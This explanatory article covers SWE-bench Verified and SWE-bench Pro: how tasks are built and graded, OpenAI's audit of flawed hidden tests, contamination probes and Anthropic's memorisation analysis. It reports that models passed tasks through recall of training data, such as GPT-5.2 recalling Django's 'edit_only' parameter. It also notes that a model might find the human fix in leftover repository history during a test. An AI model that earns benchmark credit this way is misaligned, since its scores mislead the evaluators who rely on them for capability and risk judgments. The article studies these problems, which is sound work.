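# The move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro in 2026, and its reversal

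## What is SWE-bench Verified, and how did it become the standard coding test?

SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI models write software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request in a public Python project, and a program grades the answers. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with the academics who had built the original SWE-bench. Scores on it soon became standard in launch announcements for leading models.

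On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. It asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. On 8 July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and it retracted the recommendation. It did not name a test to use instead, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

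### One task from start to finish

Django, a widely used Python toolkit for building websites, includes two validators that check whether a username is acceptable. Both compared the name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. In the bug report *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse explained that `$` in Python also matches just before a final line break, so the validators accept a username that ends with one. He proposed a new pattern that began with `\A` and ended with `\Z`.

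Another developer took on the ticket. A reviewer objected that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The developer checked, found that the existing `^` already rejected those names, and changed only the end of the pattern. The code Django merged replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file.

A change like this reaches a project as a pull request, a set of edits that the maintainers review before merging. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned pull requests into test problems. Their script puts edits to any file whose path contains a word such as "test" into the test patch. The remaining edits form the gold patch, the reference solution written by the human developers. The model gets the text of the bug report and a copy of the whole repository as it stood just before the fix. It does not get either patch or the reviewers' discussion.

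What happens next depends on the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a limit on steps. In late 2024, Anthropic described a fairly simple one in a note on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The model could run commands, view and edit files, and decide when it had finished. In a typical run, it looked through the repository, wrote a small script to reproduce the bug, edited the source code and ran the script again. That run took 12 steps, but others took more than a hundred.

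The model's edits then go to the grader. It takes a clean copy of the old repository, installs the project, adds the tests from the human pull request and applies the model's patch. If the patch is malformed, the program makes one attempt to repair it, and if that fails too the score is zero. Then the tests run, and two lists decide the result:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in. For the Django bug, a name ending in a line break is the obvious case: the old pattern accepts it and the new one does not.
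- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They are regression tests, there to catch a patch that repairs one thing and breaks another.

The median task in the 2023 dataset has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A solution gets credit only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure.

These are the hidden tests, which grade the solution and which the model does not see. In principle, a solution can differ from the gold patch and still pass. A model that copied Grosse's suggestion word for word would write a different pattern from the one Django merged, but it should still pass because both patterns accept and refuse the same names. The grading works less well when a test checks a detail the bug report never mentioned. Anthropic found failures of this kind in its own runs and called them "a little less fair".

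The main score is the pass rate, the share of tasks whose hidden tests all pass on a single attempt. In the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, OpenAI justified allowing only one attempt by comparing the model to a working engineer, who also has to write a change without knowing the correct tests in advance.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Chicago, started with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and removed any task that would not install or had no test that went from failing to passing. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function that only the fix introduces, because a solver could not know its name. This left 2,294 tasks.

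The best model in the first tests, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. It had no tools. A search program picked files by matching words in the bug report, and the model had to write its patch in one attempt. Even when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it resolved only 4.8%. Scaffolds quickly raised scores, and by August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of the full set and 43% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks.

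By then OpenAI suspected that part of the remaining gap came from flaws in the test itself. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists three defects. Some hidden tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, so they failed correct solutions. Some issue descriptions were too vague for a solver to know what to do. Some software environments were so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the model wrote.

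One of OpenAI's examples comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the bug report, a user writes that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording the maintainers chose while discussing the pull request. The bug report doesn't mention a warning, so even a model that diagnosed the problem perfectly would have almost no chance of passing.

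To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python, each of whom first had to pass a trial on tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand. They reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. Three developers separately scored each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the description was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the highest of the three scores on each question and removed the task if either was a 2 or a 3, or if a reviewer flagged any other serious problem.

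Reviewers marked 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having unfair tests. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It thought this was probably too strict, but accepted the loss to be more confident in the tasks that remained. From the remaining 540 or so, it kept as many of the long tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified with the best scaffold. Easier tasks could explain some of the increase, since Verified has a smaller share of tasks that take more than an hour. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each band of difficulty and found that they still rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain most of the tasks. This would be expected if the review had mainly removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones.

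SWE-bench Verified did not address contamination, which is a model's exposure during training to the tasks or solutions it is later tested on. OpenAI said at the time that the tasks came from public repositories and that models trained on internet text had probably seen them. The dataset is also public, including the gold patches, which are the human-written fixes. An evaluator can stop a model from looking up the answer during the test, but not from using what it learned in training. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, cuts off network access and deletes the part of the repository's history that contains the human fix, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

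### Why developers adopted it

Anthropic's 2024 note gives a developer's reasons for the test's popularity. The tasks came from actual projects rather than programming contests or job interviews. Models still had plenty of room to improve, as the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had just raised the record from 45% to 49%. The test also measured a whole agent, meaning the model together with its scaffold, which is what customers of a coding tool use.

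SWE-bench Verified was also practical to use. Grading needs no human judge, so a laboratory can run the test on every new version of a model. The result is a single percentage that the laboratory can put beside a competitor's in a launch post.

The percentages were less comparable than they looked, mostly because developers used different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Lite, the same GPT-4 model scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Developers also sometimes left out tasks that did not run reliably on their machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The SWE-bench team partly addresses these differences with a leaderboard that runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, with only a command line, but the figures in launch announcements generally came from the developer's own set-up.

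SWE-bench Verified is narrower than the phrase "real-world software engineering" suggests. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a study for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django and over 80% come from five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Those estimates may be too low. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

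### The test as a safety measurement

OpenAI used the score to assess risk as well as for marketing. Its Preparedness Framework is a policy for judging when a model could contribute to severe harm and what safeguards it then needs. In 2024, OpenAI used the framework to rate models Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories. One was Model Autonomy, roughly the ability to act for long stretches without a human. Completing software tasks unaided was a key part of that category's Medium level, and SWE-bench Verified was one of several tests for that level.

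This partly explains why OpenAI put so much effort into the review. The original SWE-bench scored models too low, which is a nuisance in a launch post but in a risk assessment could let a model cross a threshold unnoticed.

In January 2025, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to reach Medium on Model Autonomy, which OpenAI attributed to better coding and research engineering. Its poor performance on tests of real machine-learning research kept it from a High rating. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place.

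OpenAI rewrote the policy three months later. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), splits up the Model Autonomy category and makes AI Self-improvement a separate one. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI is then to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judges whether a model has reached either threshold, rather than setting a benchmark score. Coding tests are evidence for that judgement, but they are hard to interpret if nobody knows how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the test.

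### Early 2026

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks out of 500. The test seemed close to saturation, where top scores are too near the achievable maximum to distinguish one model from another.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain tried to estimate the highest score a model could achieve. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best entries on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of these by hand and judged 14 to be invalid. From this they inferred that between 5% and 10% of the whole test was faulty. On that estimate, a perfect model would score between 90% and 95%, and the leaders still had meaningful room to improve.

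A score of 80.9% leaves about 95 tasks unsolved. OpenAI decided to examine the ones that its own models kept failing.

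## Why did OpenAI stop reporting SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI gave two reasons. Many of the tasks that models still failed had hidden tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen at least some of the tasks and answers in training. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than skill. The evidence for faulty tests is strong. There is also real evidence of exposure, but it gives little indication of how much exposure raised scores, and models have since scored well above what seemed to be the benchmark's ceiling.

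### The audit of 138 tasks

OpenAI used o3, a reasoning model it had released in 2025, to select the tasks for review. Over 64 independent runs, o3 did not consistently solve 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced software engineers, twice as many as in 2024, then independently reviewed each of these tasks. When any of them flagged a problem, another team checked it.

The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks:

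- 49 tasks (35.5%) had overly strict tests, which reject correct solutions because they demand an implementation detail that the description leaves out. OpenAI called these tests "narrow".
- 26 tasks (18.8%) had unstated requirements, meaning that the tests check behaviour the description never mentions. OpenAI called these tests "wide".
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

OpenAI's example of an overly strict test is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code for errors and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

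The developers who fixed this bug wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the bug report doesn't mention it. A model could put the same logic in a function with another name, and pyreverse would draw the right diagram. But the test file would fail to load because it couldn't import `get_annotation`, so none of its tests would run and the solution would fail. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out this kind of task in 2023, and three reviewers had let this one through in 2024.

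The example of an unstated requirement, sympy-18199, comes from a library for symbolic mathematics. The library's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the bug report, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

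A model can fix that with one extra check. But the human pull request closed three bug reports and also made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three reports, while the task description contains only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two reports.

Two OpenAI researchers discussed the audit in *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space podcast interview. Olivia Watkins, who works on evaluations, said it is much easier to spot a bad test by comparing it with a strong model's best attempt than by reading the task alone. No model in 2024 was good enough to help much with this. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research who had worked on SWE-bench Verified, said of the original three reviews per task that "maybe we should have done more".

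OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it could find tests that were too harsh but had little chance of finding tests that were too lenient. Some tests are too lenient. Brand and Denain cite research in which some patches passed the SWE-bench tests but broke other parts of the project, which the researchers found by running its full test suite. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches that AI agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR adds that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Still, a score on Verified can be too high as well as too low, and the 82 tasks account only for errors that make it too low.

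### Signs that models had seen the answers

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on the task django-14725 suggested that it was drawing on information about later versions of the software. The hidden tests for that task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers, GPT-5.2 wrote that `edit_only` was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1. The model then reasoned that its copy of the code probably predated the parameter and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

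The model supplied the missing requirement from memory, apparently of Django's release notes rather than the benchmark. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered the same thing. The task is still a poor test of coding, because an equally skilled model with no memory of Django 4.1 would probably fail it. Glaese said the discovery led to a wider investigation of OpenAI's models and those of its competitors.

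This kind of contamination is hard to prevent. Benchmark developers often add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets AI companies find the benchmark's files and remove them from training data. Glaese pointed out that this doesn't work when the tasks come from public code, because the original repositories don't contain the string.

For the wider investigation, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for knowledge of every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and hidden tests, and had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the other model. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply, and adjust its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained,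 from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the examples they published.

There are three of these, one for each model, and they differ in strength.

Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the username task described earlier, django-11099. It produced the merged patch, including the line numbers. It also started the new pattern with `^`, as Django's developers did, although Grosse's bug report had proposed `\A`. This is hard to explain unless the model remembered the fix itself, not just the bug report.

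Claude Opus 4.5 correctly named a file and a method in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. The fix was to delete those lines, so Claude had recalled the old code, which any model attempting the task can read in the repository. The question also included the purpose of the change, which was to stop an automatic conversion. OpenAI presents the answer as recall of the fix. It is good evidence that Claude had learned Astropy's source code, but weaker evidence that it had learned the solution.

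GPT-5.2 was given a task ID and part of the description, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when a username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the two lines that the human fix added. OpenAI calls this "the exact gold patch", but GPT-5.2 placed the lines slightly too early in the method. Some websites send the username under another name, such as an email field, and Django checks for that just after the point where GPT-5.2's version would return. The patch would therefore lock out users of those sites. The model had clearly been exposed to this code before, but it hadn't memorized the fix exactly.

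The probe shows that all three models had learned material related to at least some tasks, but not how many. OpenAI picked out striking cases and did not report how many tasks reached the "strong" rating, so there is no contamination rate for any model. The questioner had the answers and many attempts, conditions very different from those of a model trying to fix a bug. OpenAI also left out reasoning models, the kind that set the top scores. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, but OpenAI gave no figures. OpenAI also says that models that saw a problem in training are more likely to solve it, again without figures.

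*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) tried to measure the extent of the problem by giving models only the text of a bug report and asking which file needed changing. The models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on repositories outside it, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a later paper on detecting contamination. Bug reports often give the location away, which helps explain the 53%, but the higher score on SWE-bench Verified suggests that the models were already familiar with it.

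Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring how many tasks models had seen before. Without giving the models access to the repository, they showed them a task's ID and a few fragments of its description, then revealed the rest piece by piece. After each round, human experts checked the answers for correct details that the prompt had not yet revealed. For every model tested, the experts found evidence of prior exposure on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled content from the patch or the tests. The larger figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, or described the right repair, and some of those answers could be good guesses. The smaller figure, at least 90 of the 500 tasks, is harder to explain as guessing.

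### Was there a ceiling at 83.6%?

If no model can fairly pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest fair score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score in February was 80.9%, only 13 or 14 tasks lower. Progress over the previous six months may have been slow because models had nearly run out of valid tasks to solve.

OpenAI's researchers were more careful. When the interviewer asked Watkins for the ceiling, she said it was "really hard to say", though she thought models might already have reached it. A model that scores around 80%, as the leaders then did, passes about 400 tasks. If 31 of those were near-impossible tasks from the 82 flawed ones, the model passed only 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, and still had 49 left to solve. So the leading models may still have had a good deal of room for real improvement in February, hidden by passes they should not have got.

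The estimated ceiling also depends on who audits the tasks. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the test, well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10%. They found that 35% of the unsolved tasks they sampled were invalid. Applying that rate to all the tasks that none of the five leading entries had solved gave about 6% of the test. They reached 10% by also assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved.

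OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks, a higher rate in a larger pool than Brand and Denain's 85. The differences in rate and pool size matter about equally. Brand and Denain's rate would give 48 flawed tasks in OpenAI's pool, and OpenAI's rate would give about 50 in theirs, either of which is around 10% of the test. OpenAI probably found more flaws because at least six reviewers checked each task and a flag from any one of them was enough to start a second check. Its reviewers were not necessarily stricter, since Brand and Denain say they deliberately set a strict standard to get an upper bound, and that a looser one would put the figure nearer 5%. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page now labels the test "Flawed" but still cites 5% to 10%.

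Latent Space reported in February that the original SWE-bench team also put the limit higher than 83.6%, and estimated that the test would be saturated only at 87% to 95%. That range is close to the 90% to 95% implied by Epoch AI's estimate, and it would have left the leading models at least 30 tasks short of saturation.

Scores soon settled part of the argument. Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, and a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, compared that figure with OpenAI's audit. Anthropic also reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. Vals AI, an independent testing company, runs every model in the same simple scaffold. By 1 September 2026, 16 models from eight developers had scored above 83.6% on its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table below lists Anthropic's two reported scores, followed by three of the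 16 from Vals AI.

| Model | Score | Tasks failed, out of 500 | Fewest flawed tasks it can have passed, out of 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 62 | 20 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 30–31 | 51–52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 25 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 19 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 15 | 67 |

The last column assumes that every task the model failed was one of the 82, so the true numbers are probably higher. Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously flawed. Its score of 97% is also above the upper end of both other estimates.

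This uncertainty makes it harder to infer a model's ability from its score. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had a method for converting Verified scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The method gave Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, a horizon of 6 hours, and Mythos Preview a horizon of 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because they didn't know where the test saturates, so the horizons "could really be anything".

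### How models passed the flawed tasks

Some of the 82 tasks may simply have been hard. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and it chose tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which could include some that o3 solved occasionally. A careful programmer can sometimes meet an unstated requirement by doing more than the bug report asks. In one task that Brand and Denain counted as invalid under their strict standard, the bug report says that negative hours cause a failure, and the hidden tests check negative minutes too. A good engineer fixing the hours would probably look at the minutes as well.

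Models may also have inferred the missing detail from the surrounding code. One Hacker News commenter, who had used Claude on projects with very different styles, found it good at picking up local habits. The commenter admired this trait but said it isn't what SWE-bench is supposed to measure. A model that sees pyreverse's existing `get_visibility` function might well name its own function `get_annotation`, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models might do this. It can't be a reliable way to pass, because the model has to match the name exactly and put the function in the right file, but better models should manage it more often.

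Recall has the most direct evidence of any explanation because of what GPT-5.2 wrote about `edit_only`. Chen and colleagues tested how much models depend on familiar code by disguising the repositories. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug without changing their behavior. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated between the disguised and real names so that the original tests could still grade the result.

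With all the disguises in place, pass rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models and by 14.4 points for a Gemini model, which Chen and colleagues ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the bug report had almost no effect, while new names alone lowered pass rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Most of the models' extra work went into navigating the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to submit the same patch.

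To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their reading only weakly, because with so few tasks solved, a drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

The experiment can't fully separate memory of the answers from ordinary familiarity with Django, which human programmers also have and find useful. Disguising the repositories also hides naming habits from which a model might legitimately infer a function's name. The models tested scored between 45% and 73% before the disguise, so they are not the ones that exceeded the ceiling. A direct test would be to run the newest models on the 82 flawed tasks in disguised repositories. A large drop in scores would suggest that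 the models had relied on recall or naming clues, and a small one would suggest that reviewers had underestimated what a good solver can work out.

A cruder possibility is that the model finds the human fix during the test, which can sometimes happen if its copy of the repository still contains later history. Another Hacker News commenter linked to an earlier discussion of such leaks.

### Anthropic's memorisation analysis

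In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published on 7 April 2026, Anthropic responded to the claim of contamination and accepted that it existed. Anthropic filters test material out of its training data but still saw signs of memorisation in Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a version of the test that covers other programming languages. On one problem, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human fix and reproduced the exact helper functions from that fix.

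Anthropic tested whether memorisation explained the new model's lead over older ones. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the solver had memorised the gold patch. Signs of memorisation included code copied word for word when other approaches were available, and distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic told the Claude model to disregard any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A simpler program looked for long stretches of matching comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic marked the task as possibly memorised.

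Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the marked tasks, using the whole range of probability cut-offs because any single one would be arbitrary. At its reference cut-off of 0.7, which removes between 8% and 15% of each test, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On Verified, the lead with all tasks included was 13.1 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every cut-off except the strictest, where fewer than about 30 tasks remained and the results were noisy. Anthropic says the model also improved on internal tests that appear in no training data, and concludes that memorisation does not explain the gains.

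That is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than Opus 4.6, but a much weaker defence of the 93.9% score. The method looks for copied text, and a flawed task may require only a small piece of knowledge, such as the name `edit_only`. If a model has memorised the name and writes everything else itself, there is little copied text to detect. Anthropic also acknowledges that as it put the flagged tasks back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. It says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models could not solve. Removing memorised tasks also doesn't address OpenAI's other complaint, about faulty tests.

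Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News in April that Verified was now saturated at 93.9%, and that any developer below that score still had room to improve. Another user replied that OpenAI objected mainly to tests that reject correct answers and models that remember the answers, rather than to saturation.

In June, Press (2026) disputed the claim that tests built from public data are invalid. He pointed out that models scored close to zero on SWE-bench at first, which they would not have done if they had memorised the answers. This is a good argument against the strongest version of the claim. The fixes were already public in 2023, when Claude 2 solved only 1.96% of the original tasks, so exposure alone doesn't produce a high score. But a capable model could still get its last 10 or 15 points with help from memorised fixes, which help most on the flawed tasks.

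A third user in the Hacker News thread argued that a model scoring 90% is certainly better than one scoring 40%, but that nobody can tell whether 93% beats 90% because of better engineering or better recall. By early 2026, launch announcements were comparing leading models whose scores differed by a point or less.

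## What is SWE-bench Pro, and why did OpenAI recommend it?

Scale AI published SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. It has the same basic format as SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks need much larger code changes and cover four programming languages instead of one. The tasks also come from code that Scale AI expected AI developers to keep out of their training data. OpenAI gave much the same reasons for recommending the test. It had checked Pro for contamination first, but it did not mention any check of Pro's hidden tests in its announcement.

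### How Scale AI made the tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, argues that Verified was exposed to contamination and that many of its tasks were trivial. By its count, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

Deng and colleagues chose actively maintained projects that resemble professional software for the new test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a later revision, lists the 11 public projects, including Ansible, a tool for configuring servers; qutebrowser, a web browser; and NodeBB, which runs online forums. Deng and colleagues aimed to take 50 to 100 tasks from each project so that none could dominate the score as Django does on Verified.

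Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, whereas SWE-bench used pull requests that resolved a reported issue. Scale AI looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the later one fixes a bug or adds a feature, and the model starts from the earlier one. As in SWE-bench, changes to test-related files become the hidden tests, the other changes form the gold patch, and a pair counts only if it includes fail-to-pass tests.

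SWE-bench Pro also excludes the smallest changes, so every gold patch alters at least 10 lines. The average patch alters 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, but the typical one is probably smaller, because 20 to 30 public tasks run to more than 500 lines and raise the average. A lay summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* for the machine-learning conference ICML puts typical changes in earlier tests at 12 lines in a single file.

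Software engineers then built a Docker image for each codebase, which packages the libraries and tools the project needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. Scale AI ran the tests three times and removed any that did not pass consistently. Human reviewers read the fail-to-pass tests and removed those that were too broad or unrelated to the task description. Tasks with no tests left were also removed.

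### Requirements and interface notes

In 2024, OpenAI discarded tasks that had vague bug reports or unfair tests. Scale AI instead kept tasks with poor descriptions and had people rewrite the descriptions. For example, one commit came with only the message "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The rewritten version is a full bug report that explains that the program can read older contact files but rejects version 4.0, gives steps to reproduce the failure, and describes what a working importer should do with fields it doesn't recognise.

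The writers then added a list of requirements describing the behaviour that the hidden tests check. If a test requires a particular error message, the list gives the exact wording. Where necessary, they also added interface notes with the names and locations of the functions and classes that the tests use. These additions address the faults that OpenAI later described in Verified. In the pylint task, an interface note would have given the required function name, `get_annotation`.

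Deng and colleagues give an example from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book. The task is to fetch book data from Google Books when Open Library's usual sources have none. The interface notes list four functions and two classes, the file they belong in, and what each should do. `fetch_google_book` takes a book's 13-digit ISBN and returns the raw data from Google, or nothing if the request fails.

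This makes the grading fairer, but it also settles much of the design before the model starts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may make tasks too prescriptive. Scale AI's launch post criticised earlier tests for leaving out the ambiguous issues that real developers face, yet Pro's notes are meant to remove that ambiguity. A high score therefore shows that a model can carry out a detailed specification in a large codebase. It is weaker evidence that the model can work out what a user wants. Watkins said an ideal coding test should measure open-ended design decisions. The notes also help only if they cover everything the tests check, and later audits found many tasks where they did not.

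### The three splits

| Split | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public repositories with copyleft licences | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held out | 858 | 12 other public repositories with copyleft licences | Scale AI keeps the tasks private and does not plan to publish scores on its leaderboards |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Scale AI keeps the tasks private but publishes scores |

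The languages are Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Deng and colleagues list the thin coverage of Java, C++ and Rust among the test's limitations.

The held-out tasks are meant to detect overfitting. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on similar private ones, its developer might have tuned it to the public set. Scale AI bought some of the commercial code and got the rest from companies it had acquired and start-ups its employees had founded. The commercial split has about 15 tasks per codebase, far fewer than the public split.

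Scale AI first tested the models in a single scaffold, SWE-agent, with a limit of 200 turns. GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Both models had scored above 70% on Verified.

Scale AI has offered two explanations for the lower commercial scores. In the paper, Deng and colleagues point to the greater complexity of business code. Scale AI's launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), treats the drop as evidence that models are worse at problems they have not seen before. The two splits use different projects, so the scores don't show whether private code is harder, models get some help from having seen the public code, or both.

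### What a copyleft licence can prevent

Django has a permissive licence, which lets a company reuse the code in almost any product. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release their own source code on the same terms. A company that sells a closed model might worry that training on such code would extend this requirement to the model or to the code it writes. Deng and colleagues therefore considered copyleft code unlikely to appear in commercial training data.

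The launch post went further and described the tasks as code that models had not trained on. The test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, uses the phrase "legal deterrent", which is closer to what a licence can do. Anyone can still download the code from the internet. A developer that thinks the legal risk is small, or that the licence's condition doesn't apply to models, can train on it, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

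Even developers that try to exclude copyleft code can end up with some of it. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) examined The Stack v2, a training dataset of about 583 million distinct files that is supposed to contain only code with a permissive licence or no licence. But programmers copy files between projects, and the copy may not carry the original licence. The study traced files to their first known appearance and found about 2.9 million that came from projects with restrictive licences. That is only 0.5% of the dataset, so filtering by licence may still keep out most copyleft code. However, the method would miss copies that someone had edited even slightly.

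*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) reports that GPT-4, a commercial model, rarely produced copyleft code in response to a single request. It seemed more likely to do so when more of the surrounding code matched an existing copyleft project, and a model working on a Pro task has access to the whole repository.

*AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the forum of the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, searched for copies of Pro's public tasks and found text from the gold patch in other public repositories for 234 of the 731 tasks. The audit could not date these copies, and some may be forks of the original project or copies that people made to run the benchmark. Only 12 tasks overlapped with the audit's own index of code collections. Its results need some caution because it counts 76 "source repositories" in a set that has 11. *AgentSeal* measures whether the answers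 were available to train on, and stresses that this does not show that any model memorised them.

Dan and colleagues concede that the public projects and their fixes are older than the models they tested, so they can't rule out memorisation. The held-out split has the same problem because its code is public, even though its tasks are private. Only the commercial split uses code that isn't public. OpenAI recommended the public split, which is the one other developers can run themselves.

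### OpenAI's reasons

On the Latent Space podcast, Watkins first said that Pro's tasks were bigger and harder than Verified's, most of which reviewers had estimated would take less than an hour. Deng and colleagues say that Pro's tasks may take a professional hours or even days. Watkins also liked Pro's wider range of repositories, languages and types of problem.

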